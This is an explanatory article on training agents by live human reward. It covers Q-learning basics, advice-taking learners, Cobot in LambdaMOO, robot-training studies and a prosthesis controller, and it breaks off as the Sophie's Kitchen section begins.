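# Training agents by live human reward, from advice-taking learners to TAMER and COACH

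## What does it mean to train an agent by live human reward?

In training by live human reward, a person watches a computer program or robot, called an agent, and marks its behaviour as good or bad while it is acting. The agent adjusts its behaviour in response to those marks. The trainer does not write code or control the agent directly. Computer scientists have tried the idea since the 1990s on games, simulated worlds and small robots. Their vocabulary comes partly from animal training and partly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error.

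In a typical example, Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, asked nine people to train a program to play Tetris, the puzzle in which falling pieces have to fill complete rows. The trainer pressed "p" for approval, "n" for disapproval, or neither key to give no feedback. Pressing a key several times in a row made the signal stronger. Any press made while a piece was falling counted towards the previous piece, and trainers were told not to judge a move until it was complete. They were also told that if the program never made the move they wanted, they could scold it more and praise it less until the move appeared, then reward that move heavily.

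After some practice, the real run lasted about fifteen minutes and ten games. In the third game, the agents cleared 66 rows on average. By the end of the fifth, most trainers had stopped pressing keys because they didn't think they could improve the agents' play any further. The agents never had access to the score, so everything they learned about good play came through the two keys.

### The basic terms, in a grid of 30 squares

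Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a score, and its terms are easier to explain with a task smaller than Tetris. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) uses a grid of 30 squares with some walls, a start and a goal. A simulated robot moves one square up, down, left or right about every 0.8 seconds, but stays where it is if a wall is in the way. The shortest route to the goal takes 19 moves.

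The square the robot occupies is the *state*, and each of the four moves is an *action*. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state; here one could draw it as an arrow in every square. A *programmed reward* is a number that code computes from the state of the task. Suppose the code gives a reward of 1 when the robot enters the goal and 0 for every other move.

The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. The *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much future reward counts. The agent maximises r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … With γ at 0.99, the reward at the goal is worth about 0.83 to a robot standing at the start, 19 moves away. With γ at 0.9 it is worth about 0.15, and with γ at 0 it is worth nothing until the last move. An agent with a discount factor at or near 0 is *myopic*.

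The *action value*, Q, is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect after taking a given action in a given state. Thirty squares with four moves each make a table of 120 such numbers, and an agent that had them all right would only need to pick the largest in each square. *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm from 1989, estimates them from experience. After each move the agent applies the following update, which Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, set out in their survey of the field:

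Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the old state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the new state. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is a step size. The bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate of the action's value and the old one.

If the table starts at zero, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the robot's first arrival at the goal raises the value of its last move from 0 to 0.5 and changes nothing else. On a second run along the same route, the value of the move before that rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Each run extends the reward's effect back by one square, so the first move out of the start keeps a value of zero until the nineteenth run. Working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a reward is the problem of *credit assignment*, and it is much of the reason reinforcement learning takes so many trials. A person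 watching the robot could reward its first move right away by pressing a key.

With human trainers, it matters a great deal whether a task is episodic or continuing. In an *episodic* task, the run ends at the goal or at a failure and a new one begins, and reward from the new run doesn't count towards actions in the old one. In a *continuing* task, the run never ends from the learner's point of view. Knox and Stone made their grid task continuing by treating the jump from the goal back to the start as one more move. The robot returns to the start in both versions, but in the continuing one, praise early in one run can raise the value of moves late in the previous run.

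### The shaping problem

Reinforcement learning normally starts from a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the reward function and the discount factor. Knox and Stone took the reward function out. In what they called the shaping problem, the agent receives a sequence of states and chooses an action in each. From a person who is watching, and who understands how to measure performance, it also receives occasional positive and negative numbers that correlate with that person's assessment of its recent actions. The question is how the agent can learn the best possible policy from this input alone. (Their 2009 papers call the numbers "human reinforcement"; "human reward" and "evaluative feedback" are later names for the same thing.)

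The researchers removed the programmed reward because a reward function, together with the rest of the decision process, already determines which policies are optimal. If it stays in, the trainer no longer has the final say. Without it, a person can teach any behaviour the agent can represent, including one no programmer thought to specify, and can later change her mind. The researchers also hoped agents would learn faster, since trials are expensive outside a simulator. A robotic car, for example, cannot make a thousand attempts at learning to drive on mountain roads.

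But "best possible" has to be judged by some standard, and in this problem the agent has no access to it. In the Tetris study, the experimenters counted cleared rows, while the program had only key presses to learn from. Knox and Stone later named the two standards. The *task objective* is what the trainer wants, such as for a robot to come to her. The *learning objective* is what the algorithm maximises, such as the sum of all future praise. An agent can do very well on the learning objective and badly on the task objective, and Knox and Stone's 2014 article contains many examples.

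The word "shaping" has two meanings. In animal training, where the psychologist B. F. Skinner developed the idea, it means rewarding successive approximations to the behaviour one wants. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) gives the example of teaching a dog to touch a coloured circle on a wall. The trainer first rewards the dog for walking up to the wall, then only for touching the wall, then only for touching it higher up. In reinforcement learning, "shaping" more often means adding a bonus to a programmed reward so that the agent learns faster. In the grid, a programmer might add 0.1 for every move that shortens the distance to the goal. The shaping problem takes its name from the first meaning, and it has no programmed reward to add a bonus to. Najar and Chetouani use the term more broadly, for any method of feeding human input into a reinforcement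 learner. The name "policy shaping" makes most sense in this broad use, since the method changes the agent's choice of action without changing its reward.

### Other ways for a person to teach

Besides pressing a key for good or bad, a person could teach the robot in the grid in other ways, which differ in how much they require of the teacher.

| Input | What the person does | What the person has to know |
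|---|---|---|
| Live reward | Signals good or bad just after a move | Whether the move was a good one |
| Correction | Names the move the agent should have made instead | The right move in that square |
| Advice | States a rule, such as "with a wall above you, go right" | Which situations matter, and a language the agent can process |
| Demonstration | Drives the robot to the goal | How to do the whole task with the robot's controls |
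| Comparison | Watches two recorded runs and picks the better one | Which run is better overall |

*Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) combines demonstration with human reward in a grid world of 30 states. One of its authors steered the agent from start to goal once with the keyboard, then trained it with rewards. Steering is easy in a grid but much harder with a simulated helicopter, which takes an expert to fly, or a robot with too many joints to control by joystick. Knox and Stone argue that people who can't demonstrate such a task can still judge the result. They argue that the same is true of people who can't give advice, because people often know that something went badly without knowing why. Knox, Fasel and Stone add that criticism is probably less tiring than remote control, which sounds plausible, but they did not measure it.

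However, a key press carries very little information. In a square with four possible moves, a trainer may have to reject three before the agent tries the right one, whereas a correction identifies the right move after the first mistake. Najar and Chetouani place the kinds of input on a scale from exploration by the agent to control by the teacher. Demonstration is at the control end, and evaluative feedback is near the exploration end, next to learning with no teacher at all. Evaluative feedback still has one advantage over unaided trial and error, because the agent can stop searching once it has been praised for the right action.

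Comparison is the form of feedback most similar to live reward, and Najar and Chetouani class both as evaluative feedback. The two methods differ mostly in timing. Someone comparing two recordings can take a minute to decide, so reaction time doesn't matter. But the answer covers a whole stretch of behaviour, and the algorithm has to work out which moves made one recording better than the other.

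### Late signals with no fixed meaning

Unlike a programmed reward, which arrives on time at every step, human reward is often late or missing. Drawing on a psychologist's measurements of reaction times, Knox and Stone assumed that nobody responds to an event in less than 0.2 seconds, and many responses take far longer. This delay hardly matters in Tetris, because the program places less than one piece per second. But in Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one, the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds. A reward that comes 0.6 seconds after the event is then four actions late, and it doesn't directly indicate which action the trainer meant.

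Trainers give no feedback on most actions, and that silence is hard to interpret. The trainer may be satisfied, may be distracted or may have stopped training. Knox, Fasel and Stone point to Cobot, a software agent that took feedback from the users of a text-based online world. It received less and less feedback over time, even though it was learning the behaviour those users preferred.

The other, deeper difficulty is that a person's key press has no defined meaning. In reinforcement learning, the 1 at the goal of the grid is by definition one unit of the total that the agent should maximise. In Knox and Stone's grid experiments, one key sent +1 and the other −1, but the designers had picked those numbers and did not reveal them to the trainers, who knew only that faster pressing meant stronger feedback. A signal may not even refer to something the agent has already done. Knox and colleagues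 imagine a dog staring at a cupcake while its owner shouts "No!". She is objecting to what she thinks the dog will do next, not to where it is looking.

So suppose that the robot moves one square to the right and the trainer presses the approval key. Researchers have built learners on at least four readings of that press:

- It is a reward to maximise, so the agent should value whatever led up to it and try to collect as many more as it can.
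- It is a label on the action, in which the trainer has already weighed the long-run consequences, so the agent need only choose the move that it expects to earn the most immediate approval.
- It is evidence that moving right is the correct action in that square, and how strong the evidence is depends on how often trainers make mistakes.
- It is a comment on improvement, meaning that the move was better than the agent's usual behaviour there (close to what reinforcement learning calls the advantage), so the same move may earn nothing next week.

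These interpretations of feedback can lead to quite different behaviour from the same key presses. A trainer might praise every correct move on the first few runs, then stop once the robot reliably finds its way. An agent that treats praise as reward and silence as zero now receives less reward for the correct route than before, and may drift away from it. An agent that treats praise as a label for correct moves and ignores silence does not change its behaviour. If praise signals improvement, the silence is expected, because the robot is no longer getting better. Knox, Fasel and Stone conjectured in 2009 that people do reward improvement more than absolute quality, much as people don't keep congratulating a high-school senior for knowing long division. They said they had not tested this conjecture.

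## How did the first advice-taking learners use what people told them?

In 1959 John McCarthy proposed the Advice Taker, a program whose behaviour people would improve by giving it new statements rather than by rewriting its code. According to Najar and Chetouani, the first such system was built around 1981. It played cards, and people gave it concepts, rules and heuristics written in the programming language LISP. Its designers divided advice-taking into five steps: receive the advice, convert it to an internal form, make that form usable, combine it with what the program already knows, and judge whether the advice was good. Reinforcement learning offers a natural way to do the last step, because an agent with a programmed reward can follow a piece of advice and see how much reward it gets.

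Clouse and Utgoff (1992), in *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning*, used a very simple kind of advice. Their trainer watches the learner and tells it what action to take when it is doing badly. In the grid of 30 squares, a person who saw the robot bumping into a wall could tell it to go right, so it wouldn't have to search for the correct move. But the advice covers only what the robot should do now, so the trainer may have to step in again if it gets stuck at another wall.

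Najar and Chetouani call this *contextual* advice, because the learner must work out from the current state what the advice applies to. The guidance messages in Sophie's Kitchen, a later simulated kitchen, are also contextual. *General* advice includes its own conditions, as in "with a wall above you, go right", so a person can give it once and leave the agent to apply it.

### From a rule to network weights

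Maclin and Shavlik built a learner that accepts general advice at any point in its training. They introduced it in *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements* (1994) and described it more fully two years later. The agent is a Q-learner that estimates action values with a neural network instead of a table. The network takes in what the agent senses and outputs an estimated value for each action. A person watches the agent and occasionally writes an instruction in a small programming language. The system compiles each instruction into new units inside the network.

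In *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, a set of course slides on the 1994 paper, Nandivada (2000) gives two sample instructions for an agent in a simple video game. In the first, if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north, the agent should move east, then north, to get around the obstacle. The second is a loop in which a surrounded agent keeps pushing east and moving east until it can no longer push or is no longer surrounded.

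To turn rules into units, Maclin and Shavlik extended a method called KBANN, which Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, developed for combining written knowledge with learning from examples. The first instruction shows how it works, with some made-up numbers. Let x₁ be 1 if an enemy is near to the west and 0 if not, and let x₂ do the same for the obstacle to the north. The compiler adds a hidden unit, which sits between the inputs and the outputs, with the activation

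σ(4x₁ + 4x₂ − 6), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The unit acts as a soft version of "and". If both conditions hold, its activation is σ(2), or 0.88. If only one holds, it is σ(−2), or 0.12, and if neither does, it is close to 0.

The compiler then links this unit to the output for moving east with a weight of, say, 0.5. Suppose that before the advice, the network's outputs were 0.5 for moving east and 0.7 for staying put. When both conditions hold, the new unit adds 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.44, which raises the output for moving east to 0.94, so the agent goes east. When only one holds, the unit adds 0.06 and the agent stays put, as it would have without the advice.

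The second half of the instruction, moving north, requires memory. The network's inputs therefore include the previous action and which advice units were active one step earlier. A second new unit becomes active if the first was active on the previous step and the agent then moved east. This unit raises the value of moving north. Loops use the same memory, with links that lead back to the first action as long as the condition holds.

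After that, Q-learning continues as usual and can change the new weights like any others. Suppose the agent follows the rule and runs into a second enemy, so the learning target for moving east is 0.2 instead of the predicted 0.94. With a step size of 0.1, the weight of 0.5 falls by 0.1 × 0.74 × 0.88, to about 0.43. After a few more bad outcomes, the rule would lose its effect and the agent would prefer to stay put again. Learning also changes the weights on the two conditions, so the agent can learn that the rule applies more widely or more narrowly than its author thought.

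### How much the advice helped

*Paper Review #5* (Gustafson, 2000), a student's review of the 1994 paper, describes the test world as a seven-by-seven grid. The agent had to collect rewards, avoid obstacles, and escape or eliminate enemies. Each episode started in a randomly generated layout and ended when an enemy caught the agent or after 500 steps. The agent could move or push in four directions, or do nothing. Its sensors divided the surroundings into sectors and measured how much of each sector each type of object filled.

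Maclin and Shavlik trained agents for 1,000 episodes, gave them one of four pieces of advice, and trained them for another 2,000. The agents in the comparison group had 3,000 episodes and no advice. Nandivada gives the average results:

| Advice | Total reward | Enemies eliminated | Rewards collected | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| SimpleMoves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
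| NonLocalMoves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| ElimEnemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| Surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

Each of the four pieces of advice raised the total reward by between 30 and 52 percent. The advice about eliminating enemies produced the most eliminations, and the advice about being surrounded produced the longest survival. The agents' networks had also grown, but extra units alone would not explain this pattern, so the content of the advice probably mattered.

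Maclin and Shavlik also varied the timing, giving advice at the start, after 1,000 episodes or after 2,000. The agents ended up with about the same reward regardless of when they got the advice. The person giving advice can therefore wait to see what the agent does wrong before writing any, but the result also suggests that early advice gave no lasting lead. Gustafson doubted that the method reduces the amount of training, since the added units and links need training of their own. The table doesn't resolve this, because it compares agents after equal amounts of training and doesn't show how long each took to reach a given level. Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, also reported that a second round of advice brought further gains, and that their method did better than a naive way of using the same advice.

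Ordinary learning protects the agent against bad advice, because it should gradually override a rule that leads to poor results. *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues, 2004) cites Maclin's 1995 doctoral thesis for the finding that agents recover reasonably quickly. Still, the agent in the example above has to run into the second enemy several times before it drops the rule, which is acceptable in a video game but not in a car.

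### English advice for simulated soccer

An observer still had to learn Maclin and Shavlik's programming language. Kuhlmann and colleagues wanted to let people give advice in ordinary English. They worked with keepaway, a part of simulated robot soccer in which three "keepers" try to hold on to the ball while two "takers" try to win it, on a field 20 metres square. The keeper with the ball either holds it or passes to either teammate. The programmed reward is constant for every time step that the keepers retain the ball, so an action's value is an estimate of how long the episode will last.

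The first half of the system translated English into CLANG, a formal language for coaching simulated soccer teams. For example, to translate "If player 2 has the ball, player 2 should pass to player 10," one rule replaces "player 2 has the ball" with the CLANG condition `(bowner our {2})`. Another replaces the phrase about passing with the action `(pass {10})`, and further rules join the two into a complete instruction. Writing these rules by hand takes a great deal of work, so the researchers had a program learn them from 500 CLANG statements paired with English versions. The learned translator got about a third of new sentences completely right and most of the rest mostly right.

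The second half gave CLANG advice to the learner, using a simpler method than Maclin and Shavlik's. A separate "advice unit" checks each rule against the current state of play. If the rule's condition holds, the unit adds 2.0 to its value for an action the rule recommends, or subtracts 2.0 from its value for one the rule warns against. The agent adds the unit's value for each action to its own learned estimate. The advice never changes, but if it is wrong, the learned estimate can move in the opposite direction until it cancels the advice.

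Kuhlmann and colleagues tested the two halves separately. For the second, they wrote down four first thoughts after watching the keepers' mistakes, and ran five training trials with each:

- **Hold:** keep the ball if no opponent is within 8 metres.
- **Quadrant:** pass to a teammate in another quarter of the field if that quarter contains no opponents.
- **Lane:** pass to a teammate if no opponent is in the triangle between you.
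- **Edge:** don't pass to a teammate if both of you are in the same 5-metre strip along the side of the field.

Hold and Quadrant consistently led to longer episodes than training without advice. Lane helped less, and Edge helped clearly in only one of its five trials. To the researchers' surprise, even Hold didn't make the keepers learn faster, although it improved their final performance. Combining pieces of advice usually gave better results than no advice but worse results than a single piece. The researchers suspected that rules recommending different actions cancelled each other out. For example, if the nearest opponent is 10 metres away and a passing lane is open, Hold adds 2.0 to holding and Lane adds 2.0 to passing, so the combined advice doesn't favour either action over the other.

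These results are encouraging but preliminary. The researchers gave the players a full view of the field instead of the simulator's usual 90-degree cone, so that the advice unit could always tell whether a rule's condition held. A real robot would sometimes apply advice in the wrong situation because it couldn't see an opponent behind it.

### Preferences between actions

The figure of 2.0 reveals a weakness in this approach. A coach may know that shooting beats passing in front of an open goal, but she has no idea how much either action is worth in units of future reward. In 2005 Maclin, Shavlik and others introduced a method that asks only for the preference. Torrey, Walker and colleagues (2008), in *Advice Taking and Transfer Learning*, explain how it works. A piece of advice has the form

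Bx ≤ d ⟹ Qₚ(x) − Qₙ(x) ≥ β.

Here x is the list of features that describe the state, and Bx ≤ d defines the situations in which the advice applies. In those situations, the value of the preferred action p should exceed that of the other action n by at least β, a small positive number. To recommend one action above all others, a person states that it is better than each of them.

The learner estimates the action values by support-vector regression, a way of fitting a function to data while keeping the function simple. It chooses the values that minimise

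ModelSize + C × DataMisfit + μ × AdviceMisfit.

The first term penalises large weights, the second penalises disagreement with the games played so far, and the third penalises violations of the advice. The constants C and μ set how much the data and the advice count. Suppose the values estimated from the games so far are 0.6 for passing and 0.5 for shooting, while the advice requires shooting to be ahead by 0.1. Keeping these values would miss the requirement by 0.2, adding a penalty of μ × 0.2. The learner balances this penalty against the penalty for fitting the games less well. As more games contradict the advice, the penalty for following it grows.

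Torrey and colleagues tested the method in BreakAway, another small soccer task, in which three attackers try to score against a defender and a goalkeeper. An agent acting at random scores in about 1% of games. Without advice, learners took about 2,000 games to reach their limit of scoring about half the time. The researchers gave other learners one piece of advice, which was to prefer shooting at a part of the goal less than 10 metres away and more than 40 degrees clear of the goalkeeper. These learners scored significantly more often until about game 1,750, then levelled off at about the same rate as those without advice. Advice therefore sped up learning in BreakAway without improving the final result, whereas in keepaway it had made the players better without making them learn faster. The benefit of advice seems to depend on the task and on how the learner uses it.

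### Advice compared with button presses

The best argument for advice is that one sentence can cover a great many states. In the grid, "with a wall above you, go right" applies to every square under a wall, whereas someone using approval and disapproval keys would have to judge moves in each of those squares separately. The difference is much greater in keepaway, because the five players can be arranged in endless ways, and the Hold rule covers every arrangement with no opponent near. Advice also avoids the problem of late signals, because the rule includes the situation it applies to, so it doesn't matter if the person takes ten minutes to write it.

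Knox, Fasel and Stone objected in 2009 that advice requires either a formal language or a machine that understands English. They pointed out that machines had understood English only in narrow domains, after people had labelled many sentences by hand, as in the soccer work of Kuhlmann and colleagues.

Large language models have removed most of this objection. As of 2026 they routinely turn English instructions into working code, without anyone collecting 500 labelled sentences for each new task. A coach could dictate the Hold rule and get a usable program back. But that program still needs a way to detect opponents and measure their distance. A simulator provides this information directly, while a robot has to get it from its sensors. English also lets a coach leave out details that she had to specify in CLANG. If she says "hold the ball when nobody is near", the language model has to fill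 in a distance, and a coach who can't read code may not notice that the program uses 3 metres when she meant 8.

Knox and Stone's point about people who can judge behaviour but not explain it still holds, because a translator can only use advice that someone has put into words. A person who sees that the keepers are playing badly but can't say what they should do differently can't offer a rule, though she can still press a key to show that she disapproves.

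Advice-taking learners such as Maclin and Shavlik's agent and the soccer players could also discover that a rule was bad, because their games kept giving them a programmed reward. An agent trained only by key presses lacks this safeguard. Advice changed which actions the agents preferred without changing the reward, much as button presses later did in policy shaping.

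## What happens when human praise is treated as ordinary reward?

The simplest way to build an agent that people can train is to replace the programmed reward in a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with the trainer's signal and leave the rest unchanged. In the Q-learning update, the reward r becomes 1 when the trainer presses the approval key, −1 when she presses the disapproval key, and 0 when she does nothing.

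One advantage of treating human praise as ordinary reward is that the designer doesn't need a theory of how people give feedback. The algorithm also handles credit assignment by passing reward back to earlier actions, so a trainer could praise the robot in the grid only at the goal or after every good move. Q-learning is also proven to eventually find the policy that collects the most discounted reward, provided it keeps trying every action in every state with suitable step sizes, and the proof doesn't depend on who or what supplies the reward.

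But the proof assumes that an action in a given state keeps earning the same reward on average. A program can easily meet this condition, but a person may get bored or change her mind. The policy that collects the most praise also may not be the one the trainer wants. A far-sighted learner might even go round in circles collecting praise instead of reaching the goal, though most of the systems below used unusually low discount factors, which reduce that danger.

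### Clicker training for robot dogs

Some of the early work borrowed directly from dog training. A clicker is a small device that makes a sharp sound. The trainer pairs the click with food until the dog responds to the click itself as a reward. Trainers call the food a primary reinforcer and the click a secondary one. The click is useful because it can mark the exact moment the dog did something right.

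Around 2002 Kaplan, Oudeyer and others adapted the technique to Sony's robot pets. Their patent *Training of autonomous robots* argues that teaching a robot a complex behaviour is much like training an animal. The European version, *autonomous robot* (2006), gives the example of digging on command. If the robot rarely digs by chance, its owner has few opportunities to reward digging. So the owner breaks the behaviour into steps and uses the secondary reinforcer to guide the robot from sitting, through a greeting, to digging. She then gives the primary reinforcer, and the robot stores the behaviour.

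In a standard learner, the action values serve part of the click's purpose, because they gradually carry the final reward back to earlier moves. Clicker training lets the owner reward the intermediate steps directly, so the robot doesn't have to complete the whole sequence by chance first. Blumberg and colleagues (2002), in *Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters*, combined ideas from reinforcement learning and animal training in a simulated dog that people could clicker-train to respond to spoken cues.

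### Cobot in the Living Room

The most ambitious of these experiments took place in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world Pavel Curtis founded at Xerox PARC in 1990. Its users move between the rooms of an imaginary mansion, talk, and act on each other with typed verbs such as "hug" and "zap". Cobot was a software agent that spent most of its time in the mansion's Living Room, usually with between five and twenty users. At first it only responded to people, by chatting and answering questions about who interacted with whom. In May 2000, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues added a learner so that Cobot could also start interactions itself, as they describe in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2000).

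Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, raise a topic of conversation in one of four ways, comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two users it had never seen interact. The other two actions started a "roll call", a LambdaMOO word game in which someone announces an opinion and everyone who shares it joins in.

Any user could type "reward" or "punish" at any time to give Cobot feedback. The designers also counted verbs users already used to show approval or disapproval, such as "hug" and "spank", as weaker signals. All feedback went to the latest of the nine actions, and the algorithm passed some of the credit back to earlier ones. Because the actions were minutes apart, users' slow reactions hardly mattered. But Cobot kept chatting and answering questions between these actions, so a user who hugged it for a good answer could accidentally reward an unrelated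 roll call.

The algorithm was a policy gradient method, which directly adjusts the probability of each action. For each feature of the situation, it stored one weight per action, and a positive weight made that action more likely. The features included how busy the room was, how many of the user's usual companions were present and whether there had been a recent roll call. One feature was always on, and its weights recorded what the user liked regardless of the situation.

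The designers gave each user a separate learner, trained only on that user's feedback. Cobot chose actions by mixing the policies it had learned for the people in the room. A single shared learner would have needed about 250 extra features to represent who was present, and would have had to discover that users' preferences differed. Cobot was getting fewer than 700 training signals a month, and the designers thought users would lose interest unless they soon saw an effect. Separate learners also stopped a few enthusiastic trainers from deciding how Cobot behaved towards everyone else.

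Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received feedback on 3,171 of them, about one in 20. The feedback came from 254 users, but 218 of them gave it 20 times or fewer, and only 15 gave it 50 times or more. For most users, Cobot learned very little, and all nine actions stayed about equally likely.

The results were much clearer for committed trainers. One woman, User M, gave feedback on 594 actions, and the policy Cobot learned for her chose roll calls with a probability of 0.99, compared with 0.22 at random. User S gave feedback only 69 times, but the policy Cobot learned for that user still commented on the mood of the room with a probability of 0.38, compared with 0.11 at random. When either of them was in the Living Room, Cobot's behaviour shifted noticeably towards what they had rewarded.

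A few users' preferences also depended on the situation. User O seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when there had already been several, or when Cobot kept repeating the same one. User P followed Cobot to its private room and trained it there, and apparently had different preferences there than in the Living Room.

### Less feedback as Cobot learned

Cobot's average reward fell, whereas in a normal reinforcement learning experiment a rise is the obvious sign of success. Users also gave less total feedback per action, counting both praise and criticism, so they were not simply replacing praise with punishment. Even Users M and S gave less feedback over time, although Cobot was learning what they wanted. In *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) attributed the decline to a mixture of boredom and satisfaction, and concluded that average reward was a poor measure of success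 in this setting.

They relied instead on how well Cobot's learned policies matched the feedback. For User M, ranking actions by how much she had rewarded them gave nearly the same order as ranking them by their probability under the learned policy. This is good evidence that the algorithm learned from its data, but it doesn't show that people in the Living Room enjoyed Cobot's remarks more in October than in May. Cobot's popularity doesn't show this either, because interactions with Cobot had already risen from 3 to more than 50 in every 1,000 events in the room when the designers introduced its social statistics, before it had a learner.

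Cobot was also an easy case for treating praise as reward, because a remark about the mood of the room probably had little effect on which opportunities came up later. A learner that considered only immediate approval would probably have found much the same preferences, so the experiment provides little evidence about which interpretation of the signal is correct.

### Training physical robots

Robots usually need several correct actions in a row, so the long-run consequences of an action matter more. In 2010 Tenorio-Gonzalez and others trained a robot by voice, turning the user's spoken judgments into extra reward. Knox and Stone note that this approach also used a programmed reward and suggestions about which action to take. The programmed reward gives the robot something to learn from when the user is silent or mistaken, but it makes it harder to tell how much the praise contributed.

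Suay and Chernova used the trainer's reward as the only reward in a 2011 study with a Nao, a small humanoid robot, which Suay (2016) describes in a doctoral thesis. The robot sat at a table and had to sort plain and patterned magnetic objects into two cups. It had to photograph each object, pick it up, move it to the correct side and drop it, sometimes switching hands. The robot learned by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.75. After each action, the trainer could use the mouse to give any reward between −1 and 1.

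In half the runs, the trainer could also give guidance by clicking on a part of the scene, which limited the robot's next action to those involving that part. The researchers also varied how many features the robot used to describe an object, and therefore how many states it could encounter. Each run continued until the robot had put three objects into each cup without help. The averages over three runs were:

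| Trainer's input | Possible states | Minutes | Actions | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and guidance | 360 | 14 | 82 | +17 |
| Reward only | 360 | 18 | 135 | −45 |
| Reward and guidance | 6,480 | 31 | 201 | +58 |
| Reward only | 6,480 | 55 | 367 | −75 |

The robot learned the task from reward alone, and guidance shortened the training, especially with more states. The last column shows the same difficulty as Cobot's falling average. The robot ended up passing the same test in all four groups of runs, but the total reward was positive with guidance and negative without it.

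The trainer gave feedback on each of the robot's first 20 actions. After that, the trainer gave feedback only on mistakes and on the five actions after each one. Silence therefore meant the robot was doing fine, but the algorithm recorded it as a reward of 0.

In the study, every action started with a value of 0.5, the step size was 0.3, and the discount factor was 0.75. Suppose an action leads to a state whose best value is also 0.5. A reward of 1 raises the action's value to 0.5 + 0.3 × (1 + 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.5), or about 0.76. If the trainer then stays silent and the next state's value doesn't change, four repetitions lower it to 0.47. An action the robot has never tried still has a value of 0.5, so it now ranks higher, even though the trainer was satisfied with the first action.

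The training probably worked anyway because the trainer criticised mistakes. A single reward of −1 lowers an action's value from 0.5 to 0.16, well below the value of a correct action that the trainer has not praised for a while. It probably also helped that the trainer, Suay, knew the algorithm and had practised many times.

Less experienced trainers had much more trouble. In a later study in the thesis, 31 people each had ten minutes to teach a Nao robot to catch small robotic bugs moving around a table. The robot had to sweep a bug towards the middle, pick it up, or wait, depending on where the bug was. The learner divided the camera's view into 100 rectangles and learned about each one separately. After training, even the best policy chose the correct action in only about 22% of positions, while always waiting would have been correct in 77%.

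Suay thought the participants had mostly behaved as the algorithm assumed, praising correct actions and criticising incorrect ones. The main problem seems to have been that ten minutes was too short for so many rectangles. Some participants saw no improvement and stopped giving rewards, or changed how they gave them in the hope of a better response. The same people were better at teaching the robot to sweep and pick up when it used another algorithm that let them name the correct action.

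### A controller for an artificial arm

Some powered artificial arms read electrical signals from the wearer's muscles and turn them into movements. New users often need repeated calibration, and most cannot adjust the controller themselves. In 2011, Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues proposed in *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* that a user could train the controller with approval and disapproval.

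Their learner had two parts. The *critic* estimated V(s), the discounted future reward expected from state s. The *actor* chose a velocity for each joint by drawing from a bell curve, with a centre and width that depended on the state. After every step, the learner computed

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

If δ was positive, the step had gone better than the critic predicted, and the actor moved the centre of the curve towards the velocity it had just tried. If δ was negative, it moved the centre away. The arm could therefore learn smooth movements without a table of every possible velocity.

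The researchers recorded muscle signals from one able-bodied person repeatedly reaching, relaxing and retracting an arm, and fed the recordings to a simulated arm with a moving elbow and wrist. The trainer saw the target posture drawn over the simulated arm's actual posture and could press a key to give a reward of 0.5 or −0.5. The learner updated every 5 milliseconds of recorded data, far faster than anyone can press keys, so each press left a trace of reward that faded over the following steps. Without this trace, the learner did not settle on an accurate policy.

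After less than ten minutes of human training, the arm followed the target angles most of the time. It also did so on muscle signals recorded on a different day. A learner with a programmed reward for being close to the target also followed the angles most of the time, but it trained for 750,000 steps rather than 300,000, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of reward was better.

The result is impressive for such a simple signal, but nobody was wearing the arm or controlling it live. Giving feedback may be harder for someone who is also using her muscles to control the arm. Mathewson and Pilarski (2016), in *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent*, later studied people doing both at once.

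### Success without a score

Together, these systems showed that ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can learn useful behaviour from human reward, including on a physical robot and with continuous movements. The sorting robot and the simulated arm learned within an hour. But none of these experiments compared treating praise as reward with interpreting the same signals another way, so their successes don't show that trainers meant their praise as a reward to maximise.

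Several of the systems also had no explicit measure of performance apart from the feedback, partly because researchers chose tasks for which a programmed reward would be impractical. Pilarski and colleagues could measure errors in the arm's position because they had chosen the target angles for their experiment. But a wearer who wants to zip up a new backpack has no such list of angles, which is why she would need to train the arm by approval. Cobot's designers had no independent measure of whether users welcomed its remarks, so when the feedback dwindled, they had to infer from the feedback itself whether users were satisfied or had lost interest.

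## What did Sophie's Kitchen show about how people teach?

Cobot's designers, like most researchers who let people control an agent's reward, assumed that people would use it to judge what the agent had just done. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal of the MIT Media Lab doubted this assumption and tested it with Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which a player teaches a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2005) reported the first results.

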